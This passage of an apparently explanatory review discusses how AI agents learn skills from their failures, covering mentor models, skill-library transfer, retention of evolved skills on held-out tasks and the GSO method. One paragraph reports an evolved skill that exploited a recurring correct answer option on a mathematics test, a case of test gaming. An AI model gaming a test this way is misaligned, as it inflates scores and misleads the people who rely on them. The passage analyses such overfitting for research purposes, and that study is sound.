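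| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.4 / 40.2 | 29.5 / 47.5 | 33.5 / 55.2 | 35.1 / 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20.8 / 35.5 | 25.5 / 42.0 | 29.0 / 49.5 | 30.5 / 52.3 |

The small trained mentor beat the large prompted one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in every comparison, though by only 1.5 to 3.1 points on AppWorld. The small mentor's training benefited somewhat from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored attempts during that training.

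That judge provides the method's outside check. The judge's instructions present a reference solution as correct. The method uses no human labels, so this solution is presumably the stronger model's own attempt. If that attempt is wrong, an executor that does the task correctly can lose points and appear to have a weakness it doesn't have.

Bao and colleagues provide evidence that learning to diagnose caused part of the gain. Without the reward for finding gaps, the 4B executor's accuracy on AppWorld fell from 35.1% to 29.2%, about the same as with the untrained mentor. But they tested the skills in the same environments where the mentor had developed them, so these weren't new kinds of tasks.

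The mentor proposes tasks and learns from the executor's results, as any outside observer could, even when both start from the same 4B model. It does not predict its own success, so this also is not self-knowledge in the usual sense.

Much of what it learns isn't specific to the executor, either. Bao and colleagues moved skill libraries between eight executors. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.0% with the library built for it and an average of 41.0% with the other seven. On BFCLv3 the figures were 68.2% and 68.4%. But Qwen3.5-0.6B, the weakest executor, did better with its own library, scoring 24.3% on AppWorld compared with an average of 18.0% with the others. Bao and colleagues explain that stronger executors make fewer mistakes during training, so their libraries leave out lessons that weaker ones need. On that account, the executors differ mostly in how many of the common mistakes they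 make, though there were some differences in kind. MiMo-7B's library had a category on managing context that was missing from both of the Qwen libraries Bao and colleagues examined.

When no stronger model is available, a system can use the most common answer among its own attempts as the reference. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) does this, and uses a diagnostic prompt to compare an attempt that reached the reference answer with one that didn't. The prompt includes a warning that the reference can be wrong. If five of eight attempts make the same mistake and three are right, the method will look for the error in a correct attempt. If all eight make the same mistake, it has nothing to compare, so it is least able to find the model's most consistent weaknesses.

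### Lessons that fit only the failures they came from

One skill in SkillMentor's library explains how to turn off recurring phone alarms before a vacation while keeping the essential ones. It lists "Water Plants", "Clean the House" and "Weekly Work Standup Meeting" as the alarms to keep. An executor following it on someone else's phone could turn off a daily medicine reminder.

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, measured how often skills go wrong in this way. They compared five methods that let an agent rewrite a skill after each round of practice with a sixth that writes the skill once. All six used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on six benchmarks covering spreadsheets, clinical data, genetic data, software bugs, health questions and scientific images. The methods had marked training tasks and up to twenty rounds. They froze each final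 skill before testing it on new tasks of the same kind.

The agents in this study didn't have to predict their failures, because each benchmark's own grader identified them. The study tests the next step, turning a known failure into a lesson for other tasks. Piao and colleagues define a skill's gain as the score with the skill minus the score without it, and

retention = gain on test tasks − gain on training tasks.

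Subtracting the score without a skill allows for test tasks that are simply harder. These are some of their results, in percentage points.

| Method and benchmark | Training gain | Test gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill, clinical data | +2.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| SkillOpt, software bugs | +10.0 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| GEPA, spreadsheets | +5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| EvoSkill, spreadsheets | +17.5 | +2.5 | −15.0 |

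Of the 36 combinations of method and benchmark, 21 had a gain on the training tasks. On the test tasks, five of these kept the full gain, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than the agent's score with no skill.

The tests were small, with 17 to 40 tasks each. The best retention in the study, +3.4, comes from one extra success among 40 training tasks and one among 17 test tasks. Looking only at the 21 skills that did well in training also favours those that did well by chance, so some of the loss would appear even without overfitting. The losses on spreadsheets are harder to attribute to chance, because every existing method had negative retention on them.

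Novelty in the test tasks alone doesn't explain which skills failed. The health benchmark covered medical specialties absent from training, yet it was the only benchmark where every skill helped.

Piao and colleagues read the skills and found that those that carried over badly often turned the fix for one failure into a rule for every task. In one run, SkillOpt's second round added general checks on files and tables, which raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. Its ninth round changed an instruction to create summary files when required into one to always create them, and the training score rose by 5 points while the test score fell by 5. The researchers present these as examples and didn't count how often each kind of rule occurs.

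Overfitting can look like a large improvement. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) describes a mathematics test in which one answer option recurs and is correct whenever it appears. An evolved skill included a rule for picking that option. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with the option but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71, where the rule didn't apply. Overall accuracy would still have risen from about 35% to 56%.

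Results were more favourable in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), where skills that evolved from failures on some groups of questions improved performance on every group tested and raised the average success rate from 53.2% to 59.4%. The groups all came from one benchmark, ToolQA, so this is again transfer within one kind of task.

Piao and colleagues' remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), keeps a general guide to writing skills instead of the skills themselves. The guide has six parts, such as how to read a task and how to check a result, and never names a particular file or column. For each new task, the model uses the guide to write a fresh skill from the files and tools available, and discards it afterwards. When a training task fails, the model traces the failure to one part of the guide and rewrites only that part. For tasks marked pass or fail, the change stays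 only if

tasks fixed − 2 × tasks broken > 0

on a separate set of marked tasks. A change that fixes five tasks and breaks two stays, while one that fixes four and breaks two doesn't.

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points over the best existing method. But it also checks its output and can retry once at test time, which the other methods can't do. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the method produces the gain. On the scientific images, GSO scored 5 points lower in training than the agent without a skill but 11.7 points higher on the test, so the test gain can't be an improvement carried over from the training tasks. Piao and colleagues also didn't test whether a guide learned on one kind of task helps with another.

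They also tried replacing testing with a model's judgment, which is relevant to unmarked work. A model can apparently recognize a bad skill much more easily than it can predict whether the next edit will help. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated finished skills by reading them, and in 108 of 126 pairs the skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score. It was much worse at predicting the effect of a single edit, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the real change on spreadsheets and about zero on the clinical and genetic tasks.

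*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) found a similar gap between diagnosing weaknesses and fixing them when models of four sizes tried to edit their own weights. Models with 4 billion parameters or more used the testing tools, but only the 27-billion-parameter model acted on its test results and improved on new problems. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and the two middle-sized models broke themselves with their edits.

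A developer who let a model propose its own lessons for unmarked programming jobs could not use the rule that protects GSO from harmful edits, because that rule needs marked tasks of the same kind. Yang and colleagues' use of learned self-assessment to select medical training questions had the same requirement. Without marks, the developer would have to rely on the model's judgment of each edit, which is the kind of judgment that did worst in Piao and colleagues' tests.
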